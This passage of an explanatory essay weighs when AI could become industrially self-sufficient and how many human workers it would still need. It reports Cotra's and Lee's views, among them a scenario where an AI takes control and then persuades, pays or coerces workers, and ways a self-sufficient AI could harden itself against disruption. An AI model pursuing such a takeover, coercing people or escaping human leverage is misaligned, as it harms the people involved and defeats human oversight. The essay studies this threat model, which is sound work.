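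Lee says a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots would show he was wrong, even if the robots weren't very good. The 2026 sales figures are evidence against him, but they aren't decisive because most of the robots went to shows, classrooms and laboratories. Growth in the number of robots doing paid maintenance would be much stronger evidence.

### Ways round robots

An AI might become self-sufficient without humanoid robots. Cotra imagines a superintelligent system directing people and robots in laboratory research until it has created tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Future AIs might run inside something like bacteria, which can reproduce within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper, cites biology as a hint that industry could eventually double in days or weeks.

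Bacteria prove that small machines can copy themselves quickly, but they don't make computers or run AI models. Somebody would have to invent versions that did, and experiments with living cells take time however clever the experimenter is. Lee compares the problem to building an artificial bird. Engineers have made aircraft that fly much faster than birds, but they are nowhere near making one that can land on a branch and use as little energy as a bird. He accepts that a clever enough AI would probably find a way but thinks it could take decades.

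There is too little evidence to put a date on this route, so uncertainty should be wide in both directions. Lee's description of today's obstacles seems accurate, and Cotra's ten years would require solving several hard problems quickly and at the same time. Still, giving AI self-sufficiency less than a 10% chance within 20 years seems overconfident. Twenty years is long enough for companies to build tens of millions of robots and train AI alongside a generation of chip engineers, even if useful humanoid robots are ten years away.

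### Why the number matters more

Cotra guesses that AI needs tens of millions of people today, and Lee agreed. Some of these people are rarely thought of as AI workers. Neel's *The Planetary Factory* mentions equipment operators at bauxite mines in Guinea, cobalt miners in Kolwezi, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and technicians in Taiwanese chip factories. Any count depends on whom it includes, since most of what these people produce isn't used for AI. The IMF's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025) estimates that data centres could come to use 2% of the world's copper. But a mine can't supply that 2% with 2% of its workers, because it needs nearly its whole crew to operate at all.

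Cotra accepts that an AI might take control long before it could survive without people. It would then have to persuade, pay or force however many people it needed.

An AI that needs tens of millions of workers in dozens of countries needs something like a functioning world economy. Many workers could strike, and governments could stop them from working. A large company, a small dictatorship or a cult could supply the workers if the AI needed only a few thousand. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had about 10,000 members in Japan, including trained chemists and engineers. Cotra therefore thinks that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, the success of a takeover could depend heavily on a few coerced or willing people.

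People's leverage over an AI also depends on which people it needs. Lee can imagine an AI directing workers through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes people would refuse to live that way. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Forethought also expects a period in which AI does the thinking and people do the physical work. If the AI supplies all the knowledge, almost anyone can replace a worker who quits, so strikes would be much less effective. A few hundred engineers with skills nobody else has could stop the whole system by refusing to work, but they would also be easier to find and threaten.

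The number of people AI still needs is a better warning sign than the date it becomes fully self-sufficient. Cotra would like researchers to map every step of AI production, record what people and machines do at each one, and track how the number of people changes. The count would be imprecise, but a fall from 30 million to 300,000 would be obvious.

The same map would also show how much people depend on AI. By the time AI needs only a few thousand people, hardly anyone may know how to run the power plants and chip factories without it, unless governments have paid to keep people trained.

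### Would a self-sufficient AI still be fragile?

At first, a self-sufficient AI would rely on today's equipment and share its weaknesses. Its electricity would pass through the same transformers, and its chips would come from the same few suppliers. The IMF notes that China refines 80% to 90% of the world's silicon, gallium and rare earths, and Black reports that China shipped more than 97% of humanoid robots in the first half of 2026. A war or earthquake where they are made could therefore interrupt the supply of robots as well as chips.

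Replacing people with robots would also create new common-cause failures. After the CrowdStrike failure, technicians repaired many computers by hand. If they had been robots running the same faulty software, they could have failed along with the computers. Robots also need charging, so a long blackout could stop robot crews from restoring power. The AI could keep some robots on older software and give others their own solar panels, but it would have to do this before the failure.

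It could recover quickly from some kinds of damage. If robots can double their number in a year, the time needed to replace losses is:

years to recover = log₂(1 ÷ share that survives)

A disaster that destroyed half the robots would delay the AI by one year, and one that destroyed 90% would delay it by a little over three. Existing chips could keep working for much longer than that if the surviving robots maintained them. But the formula assumes that the survivors include everything needed to make more robots. Losing the only factory that makes an essential machine could do more harm than losing 90% of the robots, because the AI would have to rebuild that factory without the machines it made.

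An AI with time and resources could remove many of these weak points. It could store spare transformers, fit devices that block currents from solar storms, and build backup copies of each essential factory on different continents. Its factories would not need cities or ports full of people nearby, so it could build them in places with few earthquakes and strong sunlight. They would still need water, minerals and transport, and every duplicate would use robots and materials that could otherwise go into growth.

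Moving industry off the Earth would take longer. Jack Clark describes a paper that proposes building self-sustaining industry on the Moon within a few decades, through six generations of equipment. The first would make simple things such as water, crude alloys and solar cells. Only the last would make all its own electronics, so the early ones would depend on chips from Earth. A lunar factory would be safe from hurricanes and wars over Taiwan, but the Moon has no atmosphere or global magnetic field, so particles from the Sun would reach the equipment directly.

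A single AI in secure control could safely spend decades on such precautions. Several AIs competing for power might keep fewer spares to grow faster, as some AI companies do now.
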